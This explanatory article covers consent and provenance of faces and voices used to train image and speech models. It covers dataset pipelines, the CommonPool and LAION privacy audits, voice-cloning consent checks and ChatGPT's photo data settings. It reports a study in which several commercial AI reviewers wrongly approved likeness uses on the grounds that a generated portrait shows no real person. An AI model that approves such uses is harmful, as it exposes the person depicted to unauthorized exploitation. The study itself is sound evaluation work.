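# Consent and provenance of faces and voices in generative AI training

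## What is taken when a face or voice is used for training

Generative AI models are programs that developers train on large collections of examples to produce new pictures, speech or text. For image and speech models, many of those examples are photographs and recordings of real people. Developers gather much of this material from the open web, usually without contacting the people in it. Disputes over the practice are about consent, meaning whether a person agreed to a use of their face or voice, and provenance, meaning where a file came from and what happened to it afterwards. Several parties can have a say over one photograph, and a model can use the same face in different ways, so neither consent nor provenance is a single yes-or-no matter.

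For example, a couple hires a wedding photographer, who later posts a picture of the crowded dance floor on her studio's website to attract customers. About thirty guests are recognizable in it, including a cousin of the bride who doesn't know the studio has a website. The page also has a short video of the best man's toast.

### How a model learns from a picture or a voice

Many current image models learn to generate pictures by training on photographs mixed with random noise. Let $x$ be the photograph, converted to a compact grid of numbers, and $\epsilon$ be random noise of the same size. In the usual form of the method, the developer picks a number $t$ between 0 and 1 and blends the two: $x_t = (1-t)x + t\epsilon$. The network receives the blend, usually with some description of the picture, and estimates $\epsilon - x$, the direction from the picture toward the noise. The training program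 measures the error and adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, to make the error slightly smaller. After enough repetitions, the network can start from pure noise and work backward in steps to a new picture.

In *LLaDA-Image*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a recent open model of this kind. They trained it on about 220 million samples, 98% of them real images, which they collected from web sources and curated collections. "People" is one of four content groups in the later, captioned stage of training. Their filters check each file's size, validity, aesthetic score and technical quality. A professional wedding photograph would probably pass all of them.

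The dance-floor picture, like millions of others, then changes the model's parameters by a tiny amount. The model does not store the picture as a file, although some models can reproduce particular training images almost exactly. Usually, the cousin's picture contributes a little evidence about how colored light falls on a cheek or how people hold a glass while dancing. Developers reasonably say that this is far from copying her.

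Speech models often learn by prediction instead. Qwen (2026), Alibaba's model group, trained Qwen3-TTS on more than five million hours of speech in ten languages. Software converts the sound into a sequence of numerical codes, and the model learns to predict the next codes from a text and the speech so far. The best man's toast would be a few minutes among those millions of hours.

### General training, fine-tuning and reference input

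All of this is general training, which combines one person's data with data from many others. Two other uses focus on a single person. In fine-tuning, a developer or customer trains a finished model further on one person's data. With reference input, a user gives the finished model a photograph or voice sample, and the model imitates it without further training. Qwen's system supports all three and needs a reference clip of only three seconds. The model turns the clip into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for samples of the same voice, and uses it to speak in that voice.

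Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026), in *Alania-2*, give unusually full details for a commercial Turkish speech system, including who gives permission at each point.

| Use | One person's share of the data | What it leaves behind | Who gives permission in Alania-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General training | Any part of 1,772 hours of real speech | Small changes to parameters that all voices share | Whoever put the YouTube video under Creative Commons terms |
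| Fine-tuning | 1 to 5 minutes | A small add-on for that voice, trained in about two minutes | The speaker, who reads a random sentence aloud in a live check |
| Reference input | 3 to 30 seconds | No change to the model | The user, who states that the speaker agreed |

The live check is a serious safeguard. The sentence expires after 15 minutes, and in tests on 13 consenting speakers the voice comparison wrongly accepted 0.45% of impostor pairs. But the check covers only fine-tuned clones, not those made from a short reference clip. Fine-tuned clones match the speaker more closely, scoring 0.77 on a similarity measure against 0.66 for clones from a clip, but the clip alone achieves most of that similarity. Saygili and colleagues acknowledge the gap and plan to add live checks for reference clips.

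Pictures follow the same pattern. *PairHuman* (2025), which presents a dataset of two-person portraits, lists five images per subject for one fine-tuning method. Chen and colleagues built a separate path for reference input into their image model. It takes in the user's photograph both as a summary of its content and as fine visual detail, and the combination helps preserve the person's identity in an edited picture. Somebody who wanted a fake image of the cousin could therefore use the studio's photograph as reference input and would not need a model trained on her.

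Speech generated from a person's voice can also be used to train another model. *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026) reports training a speech recognizer on 80 cloned child voices, with 200 utterances for each, so reference input for one model became general training data for another. About 90% of Alania-2's training speech is synthetic and came from a larger model. The people whose speech trained that larger model therefore contributed indirectly to Alania-2, but a list of Alania-2's recordings would not include them.

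### From the dance floor to the data center

Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, offer a useful set of names for everyone along the route. The couple, the cousin and the other guests are *data subjects*, the people the picture is about. The photographer is probably the *data owner*, since whoever creates an image usually holds the copyright, though her contract could have passed it to the couple. Her studio is the *uploader*. The company that runs the website is the *site host*, which sets the terms of service and can post a robots.txt file asking automated crawlers to stay away. (A guest who posts her own selfie from the party is subject, owner and uploader at once, which is one reason people run these roles together.)

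The next party is a *web archiver* such as Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies much of the public web. A *dataset curator* extracts image addresses and captions from the archive and filters them. The curators of CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs, released only the addresses and captions. A *distributor*, the platform Hugging Face, offers that list for download. The *dataset user*, typically a model developer, downloads each picture from its listed address and trains on it. The last two parties are the *model user*, who types a request, and the *model subject*, whose life the model's output affects and who may or may not have been in the training data.

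Each step loses information about an image's origin. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, point out that CommonPool's extraction uses the image file's address and ignores the page that displayed it. For the wedding picture, that would separate the photograph from the studio's name and any notice printed beside it. The file may be stored by a delivery company that knows little about its owner. Tracing ownership proved so hard that Lee and colleagues treated whoever placed the image on a web page as the owner. Nobody is likely to find the cousin if it is this hard to find the photographer, who has a business and a website.

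### Copyright, likeness and personal data

Three bodies of law meet in this photograph, and they protect different people.

Copyright in a photograph protects the photographer's expression, such as her framing, timing and choice of light. It arises automatically when she takes the picture and gives its holder control over copying, subject to exceptions. Courts are still working out how those exceptions apply to AI training. The subject's face is not the photographer's expression, so copyright gives the person photographed no rights.

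Rights in a likeness belong to the person shown, even if someone else owns the file. In the United States, the right of publicity restricts commercial use of someone's identity, and many other countries protect a person's name and image through personality rights. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 1 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2024) recommended a new federal law to protect everyone, famous or not, against the knowing distribution of unauthorized digital replicas, which are realistic imitations of a real person. Rothman (2024), in *Copyright Office Calls for Congressional Action on Digital Replicas*, observed that the Office's first report on copyright and AI "isn't really about copyright." The Office covered training in a separate volume. The proposed law would help someone if a fake video of her were circulated, but training on her picture is not, by itself,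 distribution of a replica.

The European Union's data-protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person. A photograph of a face qualifies even when it is already public, as Hong and colleagues stress. The cousin can therefore have claims against a company that stores her picture, whether or not the company trades on her identity. Stricter rules apply to biometric data, such as measurements of her face computed to recognize her elsewhere. Safeguards can fall under those rules too. Alania-2's live check compares voices, so Saygili and colleagues ask speakers to consent to the comparison separately.

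### Why the photographer cannot answer for the guests

The photographer can sell a developer a license to copy her picture for training, but that license does not cover the cousin's rights in her own face or her consent under data-protection law. The photographer can grant those only if the cousin first authorized her to, normally by signing a release, which professional models do but wedding guests generally do not.

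The same problem arises whenever the uploader and the subject are different people. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) notes that users post pictures and videos of others who have no account on the platform and so never accepted its terms. Similarly, a Creative Commons label on a YouTube video is a copyright license and does not show that every speaker in the video agreed to anything. Research on consent can also overlook the people pictured. Lee and colleagues define "data consent" as permission from the data's owner or host, which is sensible for a study concerned largely with copyright. But a dataset could respect every signal they measured and still include people who were never asked, such as the guests in a wedding photo.

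A developer may answer that the guests' permission is unnecessary because they danced in front of a professional camera, the picture was public, and general training makes no use of anyone's identity. The law gives this argument some support. The GDPR allows companies to process personal data on several grounds besides consent, and California's privacy law exempts much "publicly available" information. But it was the photographer, not the cousin, who published the picture. Hong and colleagues also draw on a long line of privacy scholarship which holds that people share things with a particular audience in mind, and that a picture on an obscure website keeps some privacy until someone collects it with billions of others. Whether a developer needs the cousin's permission depends on the place and the use, but a license from the photographer does not supply it.

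### What counts as consent

The usual tests for valid consent come from medicine. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, trace them through postwar medical ethics, which requires that a patient have the capacity to decide, adequate information and a voluntary choice. The GDPR requires agreement that is "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous," separately for each purpose, and lets people withdraw it at any time. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022) adds that the person's relevant beliefs must be true, so someone misled by the other party has not validly consented.

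The cousin's case is easy because nobody asked her anything. The best man's case is harder if the videographer does ask him whether an AI company may have his toast. He would need to know whether the company wants general training data or a clone of his voice. "Improving our services" would not be a specific purpose. His choice would hardly be free if the videographer threatened to withhold the couple's video until he signed. If he changed his mind a year later, that would need to have some effect.

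Pistilli and Trevelin doubt that generative AI can meet these tests. Their example is a voice actor who agrees to audiobook narration. The resulting model could also produce hate speech or political endorsements in that voice, and nobody could list every such use in advance. They conclude that informed consent becomes impossible. That seems too strong as a general claim, because the difficulty depends so much on the use. Consent to reference input for one named advertisement can be as specific as any modeling contract, and the advertiser can stop using the clip and delete it. A company can also delete a fine-tuned add-on. Their argument is strongest for general training, because the purposes are open-ended and removing one person's influence afterwards may mean training the model again.

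In *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues at Sony AI (2026) respond by proposing a second permission check, made when a user requests an output. A singer could then allow one kind of use and forbid another. This would suit people whom users ask for by name, but it would do little for the cousin, whose part in general training never shows up in a request that anyone could check.

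Whoever sets the rules also has to decide whether developers need permission before using someone's data (opt-in) or may use it unless the person objects (opt-out). Hutiri and colleagues argue that opt-out amounts to inclusion by default, and for the wedding guests this is plainly right, since a person has to learn that a dataset exists before objecting to it. The case for opt-out is mostly practical. Hutiri and colleagues grant that when creators hold back their work, developers lose varied, high-quality data. Nor could any developer write to everyone in 220 million pictures. Opt-in for bystanders would in practice mean leaving out crowd scenes or obscuring the faces. Obscuring faces may harm models less than one would expect: Hong and colleagues report that when CommonPool's curators trained models on blurred faces, benchmark performance stayed about the same. Those models match pictures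 with text, however, and blurring might well do more harm to a model that has to generate faces.

### Three questions about where a file has been

People use "provenance" to mean at least three things: where a file came from, what uses of it someone permitted, and whether a particular model or output drew on it. In *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) found tools that each address part of the problem, but no complete system.

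The best-known tool for recording a file's origin is the technical standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a partnership that includes Adobe and Microsoft. The standard attaches a cryptographically signed history to a file. This history could show that the dance-floor picture came from the photographer's camera and that she cropped it the next day, but not that the cousin agreed to anything. A signed release from the cousin would show what she permitted, though it would not show whether any company had trained on the picture.

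Evidence that a picture was used in training is the hardest to get. Finding the picture's address in CommonPool would show that the curators collected the link. To train on the picture, a developer would still have had to download it, and Lee and colleagues could retrieve only 9.8 million of the 12.8 million images in the dataset's smallest version. A generated picture that looks like the cousin also proves little about training, because a user may have supplied her photograph as reference input.

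Mixing up origin and permission can do direct harm. If someone runs the wedding photograph through an image generator, the new file can truthfully be labeled "AI-generated" while still showing the cousin. *Consent as Continuing Governance* (Ren, 2026) tested this situation on five commercial AI systems, using Ren's own face. Each system reviewed a request to use a portrait in a skincare advertisement, under a rule that allowed a real person's likeness only with that person's valid authorization. With no license on file and no origin record, the systems approved 0 of 29 requests. When Ren added an origin record, they approved 5 of 30, and when the record also named the requester as copyright holder of the file, 8 of 30. All 13 wrongful approvals involved an AI-generated portrait of Ren, each on the grounds that such an image showed no real person. When the file contained an explicit refusal,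 no system approved the request. Four of the five systems wrongly approved at least one request, but one face and one generated portrait cannot establish how common the error is, and Ren has a commercial project in licensed likenesses.

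## Scraping photographs and recordings from the web

CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs, is the best source for studying how a stranger's photograph ends up in a training set, because its curators documented each step and other researchers later checked the result. Companies often disclose little about their training data, so outsiders cannot tell how closely commercial practice resembles CommonPool's.

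### From a crawl to a table of links

Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DataComp*, began with Common Crawl's snapshots of the web from 2014 to 2022. Their software searched the snapshots for image addresses with alt text, the description a web designer adds to an image for people who use screen readers. This text became the image's caption. On a wedding studio's page, it might read "Guests dancing at Anna and Tom's wedding, Lakeview Barn," which reveals two names and a place.

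| Step | Image-text pairs |
|---|---|
| Extract addresses with alt text and drop repeated pairs | about 88 billion |
| Attempt to download | about 40 billion |
| Download successfully | 16.8 billion |
| Remove sexual, obscene or threatening material | 13.6 billion |
| Remove near-copies of images used for testing models | 13.1 billion |
| Draw a random subset | 12.8 billion |

The filtering step used one program to score captions for offensive language and another to score pictures for explicit content. Together they removed about 19% of the downloads. Neither program checked for names, home addresses or medical patients, so a wedding picture would pass both.

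Removing duplicates gave limited privacy protection because it could leave copies of the same picture in the dataset. The curators dropped entries that repeated both the web address and the caption. They then removed images that nearly matched their test sets, because training on test images inflates a model's score. If a wedding blog had copied a studio's picture to its own site, both copies could have stayed in.

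The curators also ran a free face detector called SCRFD over the images and recorded a rectangle around each face it found. They released a table rather than the images themselves. Each row holds an image's address, caption, size, face rectangles and hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file's exact contents). Anyone who wants the images runs a script that downloads each one from its address and blurs the area inside each rectangle.

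### What a link changes for the person in the picture

Releasing links does give the person in the picture some protection. If the studio deletes the dance-floor photograph, anyone who runs the script afterwards gets an error instead of the cousin's face. An archive of image files would still contain the photograph after the studio deleted the original.

But deletion only prevents future downloads of the picture. Hong and colleagues, who audited CommonPool, report that users had downloaded it and its related datasets 2.2 million times, including half a million times in October 2024. Those users keep whatever they fetched. The row in the table also survives, so the caption with the couple's names stays public after the picture is gone. Deleting a picture at one address also leaves copies elsewhere in place. The auditors traced one image of a U.S. military document, with a social security number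 on it, to a social media account in the holder's name. CommonPool had picked it up from a separate image-hosting site, so deleting the original post would not have affected the dataset.

The audit gives some idea of how often access changes. When Hong and colleagues ran the script on 12.8 million links in April 2025, 21.4% failed. Of those failures, 35.4% were dead or broken links, and in another 19.0% the server refused permission. Some of the refused images still opened in a browser, which suggests that the site was blocking the crawler specifically. One website, which supplied about 0.4% of CommonPool, or some 50 million images, now shows a login page. The table doesn't show whether the login was there when Common Crawl visited.

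A person who wants a picture removed from the web may first have to learn that it was posted. They then have to find every site that hosts a copy and persuade each one to delete it, and they still have no way to reach the people who have already downloaded it.

### What the CommonPool audit found

Hong and colleagues studied the smallest version of the dataset, a random 0.1% of the whole. Because the subset is random, they could scale their findings up to the full dataset and estimate the sampling error. They reported 95% confidence intervals, widened with a Bonferroni correction to account for making several estimates at once.

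Their best-known result concerns the face detector, SCRFD, which had a precision of 75.87% and a recall of 90.53% in the curators' own tests. This means that about a quarter of its detections were not faces, and that it missed about 9.5% of real faces. Recall matters far more for blurring, because a missed face leaves a person visible, while a false detection only blurs something like a clock or a dog. Amazon's commercial detector, Rekognition, scored better on both measures, with a precision of 86.09% and a recall of 93.75%. Hong and colleagues think it plausible that the curators chose SCRFD because it is fast and free.

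To see what the misses amount to, the auditors ran Rekognition on 100,000 random images from the subset. In 1,445 of them it reported a face where SCRFD had found none at all. The auditors then looked at all 1,445 themselves. They counted 854 real human faces, 357 drawings or cartoons and 234 false alarms. Scaled up to the full dataset, this gives

$$12.8\text{ billion} \times \frac{854}{100{,}000} \approx 109\text{ million images.}$$

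The interval runs from 100 to 119 million, and the lower end is the source of the often-quoted "at least 100 million."

That figure is probably too low as a count of images with an unblurred face. Rekognition also misses some faces, and the method leaves out pictures in which SCRFD caught some faces and missed others. But most of the missed faces were tiny, with rectangles under 400 square pixels (roughly 20 by 20), and few people could recognize a stranger from an image that small. The auditors did find many sharp faces among them, along with 155 images that gave a location, 52 that gave a name and 48 that showed a young child. The number of people a viewer could identify is probably well below 100 million, but nobody has measured it.

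Users can also turn off the blurring with a setting in the download script, and a program can then use the rectangles to find the faces. Blurring also leaves the caption unchanged. It therefore protects the people in the pictures mainly from users who keep the default settings.

Documents were in some ways a more serious problem than faces, because they can identify people without face recognition. A keyword search of the subset found 3,634 downloadable images that might have been résumés or cover letters. After discarding illegible and obviously fictitious ones, the auditors had 805. They matched 168 of these to a person online, usually on LinkedIn, with at least three details in common. Multiplying by a thousand gives an estimate of 168,000 such documents in the full dataset, with an interval from 136,000 to 200,000. The true number is probably higher, because the search was mostly in English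 and the auditors could not confirm people without a public profile. Some of the résumés gave a home address, a disability or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

The subset also included credit cards with names and security codes, driver's licenses, passports and birth certificates. Hong and colleagues reported only that such documents were present. They tried an automatic tool for finding personal information, but it repeatedly flagged random digits as identity numbers, so they counted only what they had checked by eye. One picture showed a child unconscious in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption. Many files also contained embedded camera data. In a sample of 5,000 images with location tags, 28.6% contained precise coordinates.

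The curators' documentation for CommonPool called the presence of sensitive data "highly likely." They intended the dataset for academic research and said they did not condone its use in deployed products, but they released the dataset's table under a license that allows commercial use. It is unclear whether any well-known commercial model was trained on CommonPool.

### LAION-5B

The commercial use of LAION-5B, by contrast, is documented. The developers of Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen all disclosed that they had trained on parts of it. The German nonprofit LAION released the dataset a year before CommonPool and built it in much the same way. *LAION-5B* (2022) describes 5.85 billion image-caption pairs that the group selected with CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits a picture.

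In September 2022 an artist who goes by the name Lapine uploaded a recent photograph of herself to a website that searches an AI training dataset. It returned two before-and-after pictures of her face, which her surgeon had taken in 2013. According to Ars Technica's *Artist finds private medical record photos in popular AI training data set* (2022), she had signed a form that allowed only private use by the surgeon. He died in 2018, and she suspects that the pictures left his practice after that. Ars Technica's reporters then found thousands of similar patient photographs in the dataset.

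Here, unusually, somebody had asked for consent and recorded its limits on paper, but the pipeline had no step that could take that record into account. When a friend of Lapine's asked how to get the pictures out, a LAION engineer replied that the best way was to ask the hosting website: "We are not hosting any of these images." LAION did have a removal form for Europeans, but The Decoder's *Patient images in LAION datasets are only a sample* points out that the group acted only when a name or similar detail accompanied the image, and Lapine's pictures had none. That rule is strange in a case like hers, because she had found the pictures by searching with her face.

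Other medical images came from parents. Lohanimit, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Image Datasets*, searched LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller collection, for pregnancy ultrasounds. They compared its images with example scans and descriptions, then trained a classifier to recognize more, and found 833 in total. Text-recognition software then found names, places, dates and phone numbers, which clinics often print along the edge of a scan. The 833 scans are a tiny share of the 400 million images, but the search covered only one narrow type of picture.

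In June 2024 Human Rights Watch (2024) reported finding 170 photographs of Brazilian children in LAION-5B. One shows a two-year-old touching her newborn sister's fingers, and the accompanying information gives both girls' names and the hospital where the baby was born. The following month, Human Rights Watch's *Australia* reported another 190 photographs, of Australian children, including one of two boys with a caption that gives their names, ages and preschool. Each time, the organization had examined less than 0.0001% of the dataset, or fewer than 5,850 image-text pairs. The true number must be far larger, but these figures cannot be scaled up as the CommonPool figures can, because the researchers looked for children from particular countries instead of sampling at random.

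LAION confirmed that the photographs were there and promised to remove them. It also argued that children and their guardians were responsible for taking such pictures off the internet, and that this was the best protection against misuse.

LAION's advice to remove pictures at the source has merit, because a list of links cannot deliver a deleted picture, but it is hard for parents to follow. Schools and hired photographers had uploaded some of the Australian pictures, and many of the photographs did not appear in an ordinary web search. One came from a YouTube video of an end-of-exams party, although the teenager who filmed it had taken the reasonable precaution of setting it to "unlisted," which keeps it out of search results.

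LAION withdrew its LAION-5B dataset because of child sexual abuse material, not privacy concerns. In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), by David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported hundreds of known abuse images in the dataset and many suspected new ones. Fortune (2023) put the number of suspected images at more than 3,200. LAION took the dataset down immediately but complained, with some justice, that it had learned of the findings from a journalist one day before publication, although Stanford had known of them for much longer.

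Eight months later, LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version with about 5.5 billion pairs. Child-protection organizations had supplied fingerprints of known abuse images and links, so LAION's staff could find matches without opening anything (LAION, 2024). They removed 2,236 links, including 1,008 that Thiel had found still working. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead, but the bound applies only to material on those lists, since abuse images that no organization had yet catalogued would not match.

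The same revision covered the children's photographs. LAION says that Human Rights Watch sent it 399 links, and that it found private information in only some of them but removed every match. Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024) confirmed the removal and gave a final count of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children. LAION also gave holders of the old dataset a list of rows to delete, which mixed the removed rows with millions of harmless ones so that nobody could use it to find abuse images. LAION could urge people to delete these rows but could not force them to, and models already trained on the old version did not change.

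### Earlier collections of faces

*Beyond Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2025) lists 13 collections of real faces that researchers had released for training face-recognition systems. Their creators no longer distribute ten of them, including CASIA-WebFace, from 2014, with half a million images of about 10,000 people, and MegaFace2, from 2017, with 4.7 million images of some 600,000 people. Withdrawn sets often continue to circulate as unofficial copies. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, for instance, is no longer available from its original source, but MS1MV2, a cleaned-up version, is still available from the people who made it.

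In 2019, Nvidia researchers extended the practice to image generation with FFHQ, a dataset of 70,000 high-quality portraits from the photo-sharing site Flickr, which they used to train a generator of realistic faces. They kept only pictures whose uploaders had chosen permissive copyright licenses. As with the wedding photographer's license, this gave them the uploader's permission without involving the person in the portrait.

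### Where the voices come from

Nobody has published an equivalent of the CommonPool audit for speech. Each of the well-known speech collections tends to draw on one kind of recording, and the collections differ a good deal in what the speakers had agreed to.

VoxCeleb consists of celebrity speech that researchers at Oxford cut from YouTube videos, mostly interviews. They built it for speaker recognition, the task of identifying whose voice is on a recording. Kato (2026), in *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*, uses VoxCeleb-trained encoders, which are models that turn a voice into an embedding. Kato also describes a later dataset, SpoofCeleb, whose makers trained 23 speech generators on the voices of 1,251 VoxCeleb speakers to improve the detection of fakes. Recordings collected for speaker recognition were therefore used to imitate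 the speakers, and someone with worse intentions could use the same files equally well.

Audiobook corpora have a much better claim to permission. Volunteers for the LibriVox project read out-of-copyright books aloud and place the recordings in the public domain. Researchers used about a thousand hours of these readings to make LibriSpeech, a standard corpus for speech recognition, and made a related one, LibriTTS, for speech generation. The reader, the uploader and the owner of the recording are usually the same person, so it is rare for one person to give away another's voice. But someone who recorded *Middlemarch* in 2008, though she knowingly gave the recording away, could hardly have foreseen a machine that speaks new sentences in her voice.

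Ordinary online video is another large source. JTubeSpeech collects Japanese speech from YouTube, which Alania-2's developers also used for Turkish. Developers use broadcasters' archives too, and one Japanese model that Kato tested was trained on a corpus of television speech. A guest on a talk show or a passer-by in a street interview is in much the same position as the cousin.

Voice actors make their living from their recordings. One public encoder was trained on the voices of about 989 Japanese actors in visual novels, games that consist largely of recorded dialogue. Kato had separately collected samples from 1,168 voice actors, mostly from their agencies' websites. The encoder's training set came with a list of performers, and Kato found about 245 of the 1,168 actors (21%) on it. The list identifies who performed in the games but does not show that the actors or the studios agreed to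 the training.

Kato's own collection is an awkward example. The study tests whether software can protect voice actors from unauthorized cloning, using demo clips that agencies had posted to attract work. Few people would object to that use as strongly as to a cloning service. The clips were equally public to Kato and to a cloning service, so Kato's use is more acceptable because of its purpose and the way Kato handled them.

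Mozilla's Common Voice, by contrast, collects recordings from volunteers, who read sentences aloud on its website and check one another's recordings. They know from the start that they are making training data, so participation is fully opt-in. The project also covers languages that commercial developers neglect. However, the volunteers' consent is less specific about how the recordings may be used, because Mozilla releases them under a public-domain dedication. Mozilla asks users not to try to identify the speakers, but volunteers who want to support speech recognition cannot prevent their recordings from being used for speech synthesis.

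Developers of current speech systems vary in how much they disclose about their training data. Qwen's developers report the number of hours and languages, but a speaker could not tell from this whether her voice is included. Alania-2's developers at least name a source and the license they relied on. Two of the public cloning systems in Kato's tests, GPT-SoVITS and Irodori-TTS, have no academic paper.

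### The case for using what is already public

The simplest defense of scraping is that the material was already on the open web. In its withdrawal notice, LAION stressed that its datasets contain only links to public content and no images. *German Court Says LAION Didn't Violate Copyrights* reports that German judges dismissed a suit by the photographer Robert Kneschke because LAION's work fell under protections for scientific research. That case concerned the photographer's copyright, not whether scraping is fair to the people in the photographs.

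Public availability is a quite persuasive ethical justification for scraping some of the material. A politician at a rally or an actor giving an interview expects strangers to watch, copy and discuss the result. About 113,000 samples in the CommonPool subset mention a well-known person, with Donald Trump appearing more than twice as often as anyone else. Free expression is another argument for scraping without consent. Historians, journalists and search engines all collect pages without asking everyone who appears in them, and a general duty to ask would let people suppress embarrassing facts. That duty would also have prevented audits of the datasets. Hong and colleagues downloaded millions of strangers' pictures to find out what was in CommonPool, and no one suggests that they should have asked each person first.

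The main reply comes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whose theory of contextual integrity holds that information remains subject to the expectations of the setting in which someone shared it. The theory considers the sender, the recipient, the person the information concerns, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. Changing any of these in a way that the setting's norms don't allow is a breach. Lohanimit and colleagues apply this to ultrasounds. An expectant mother posts a scan to announce a pregnancy, and surveys find that parents share such images mainly with family and friends. Scraping leaves the image unchanged but gives it to model developers for industrial use. The fact that anyone could see the post doesn't settle whether this new use is appropriate.

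This describes the hard cases better than a simple division into public and private does. It explains what went wrong with Lapine's pictures, which should never have been on the web, and with the unlisted video, which its maker posted deliberately but for a small audience. It also explains why people tolerate search engines. Everyone now expects them, they link back to the original page, and deleted pictures eventually drop out of the results.

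One weakness of Nissenbaum's theory is that expectations are often vague, and new technology always upsets some of them. If every unexpected use were a breach, the first search engine would have been one too. Nissenbaum therefore accepts that a new flow of information can be justified if it serves important values better than the old norms did. Under this test, a curator has to show that the use is worth the intrusion, and it isn't enough that the material was public.

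Curators defend these datasets by citing their value to research. Gadre and colleagues observe that before CommonPool, hardly anyone could study how the choice of training data affects a model, because companies kept the best datasets to themselves. Using a subset of CommonPool, they trained a model that beat OpenAI's comparable one by 3.7 percentage points on a standard image-recognition test, with the same amount of computation. LAION likewise argues that scientists can't reproduce one another's results when the data is secret.

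This benefit is real, but it justifies less collecting than took place. The winning subset held 1.4 billion pairs, about a ninth of the pool, and models trained on it did better than models trained on everything. The curators needed a large pool to discover which part was useful. Once they knew, the other eight-ninths had little purpose, yet the full table remained available for download. In face recognition, the need for scraped data looks weaker still. Borsukiewicz and colleagues report 95.67% accuracy for a system trained on artificial faces, against 94.70% for one trained on CASIA-WebFace, though the generators that make such faces are usually trained on real ones.

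LAION meant its dataset for research and advised against building finished industrial products on it, but developers largely ignored the warning, according to Knowing Machines, a research project on training data. If scientific benefit justifies an intrusion, most uses of a dataset that is open to anyone for any purpose need a different justification.

LAION argues that a public dataset is safer because outsiders can find its faults. This is the curators' best argument, and LAION's critics partly agree with it. Human Rights Watch says it could do its research only because LAION-5B was open, and that AI companies' private datasets go unexamined. Being harder to count does not make the children in those datasets any better off. It would be a bad outcome if the developers who published their sources drew all the blame and the rest concluded that secrecy was safer.

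Still, this is a reason to prefer open datasets to closed ones, and it does not show that a particular child's photograph belonged in either. Openness can also harm the people pictured. LAION's image search tool could help someone find her own picture, but it could equally help a stranger gather pictures of her. The tool's website has since gone offline, but the code is still available, so people with the skill to run it can still search the images. That group probably includes more data collectors than ordinary people who appear in the images.

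## Selfies, viral image trends and platform defaults

Many people also give AI companies their pictures directly. In March 2025 OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT, and users began turning family photographs into drawings in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. The OpenAI executive Brad Lightcap reported that more than 130 million users had made over 700 million images in the first week. In April people had ChatGPT draw them as action figures in plastic packaging, with accessories such as a laptop or a coffee cup. In February 2026 users asked it to draw caricatures of them at work, using all the information it had about them.

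A week after the Ghibli portraits began, Verma (2025) warned readers in *How to Stop OpenAI From Using Your Images to Train AI* that OpenAI could refine its technology with every photo they uploaded. Some people suspected that companies encouraged such trends to collect faces.

That suspicion goes back to the "ten-year challenge" of January 2019, when social media users posted a current photograph beside one from a decade earlier. The technology writer Kate O'Neill pointed out in Wired that the pairs would be useful for training software to recognize faces as they age. Facebook already had many of the photographs, but upload dates are unreliable and profile pictures do not always show the user, whereas the challenge produced pairs of the same person taken a known number of years apart. O'Neill did not claim that Facebook had planned this. Facebook denied starting the trend and said it gained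 nothing from it, and no public evidence shows that it trained a system on the pairs.

The later trends gave people better grounds for concern. In 2019 users were posting pictures for their friends. People who wanted a Ghibli portrait had to send a photograph to a company that trains image models and whose terms allowed it to train on what they sent.

### What happens to one selfie

Suppose the bride's cousin takes a selfie with a friend at the wedding, uploads it to ChatGPT from a free account, and asks for a cartoon version.

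The system first uses the selfie as reference input, which does not change the model. In OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), the legal basis for this step is the company's contract with the user, and no privacy setting turns the step off. Anyone who wants an edited picture therefore has to let the company process the original.

The selfie then stays in the cousin's chat history until she deletes it. As OpenAI explains in *Data controls in ChatGPT*, turning off training neither deletes nor hides saved chats. A temporary chat would have stayed out of her history and out of training, though OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

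OpenAI says its staff or contractors may also view a user's content, including selfies, to investigate abuse or a security incident, answer a support request, handle legal matters or improve its models. Opting out of training removes only the last of these reasons.

Training depends on a switch called "Improve the model for everyone," which is on by default for personal accounts. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), images, audio and video that a user uploads are "Content," which the company may use to train its models. If the cousin turns the switch off but later gives the portrait a thumbs-up, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. That would presumably include the selfie.

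OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* describes separating conversations from user accounts and filtering out identifying information before training. These precautions work better for text than for selfies, because a face remains recognizable after the name and account number are removed.

If the cousin deletes the chat, OpenAI removes it from its systems within 30 days, unless it needs the data for security or legal reasons or has already de-identified it and separated it from her account for model improvement. If she left the training switch on and deleted the chat a month later, she might be too late to keep it out of training. Opting out covers only new conversations. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, is more explicit about this limit. Its *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* warns users that their data will stay in models already trained and in training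 that has already started. The safest time to change the setting is before uploading anything.

The caricature trend drew attention to a different setting, memory, which lets ChatGPT use details from earlier conversations. A user alarmed by how much the caricature revealed might turn memory off, which would make later answers less personal but would not stop OpenAI from training on the user's conversations.

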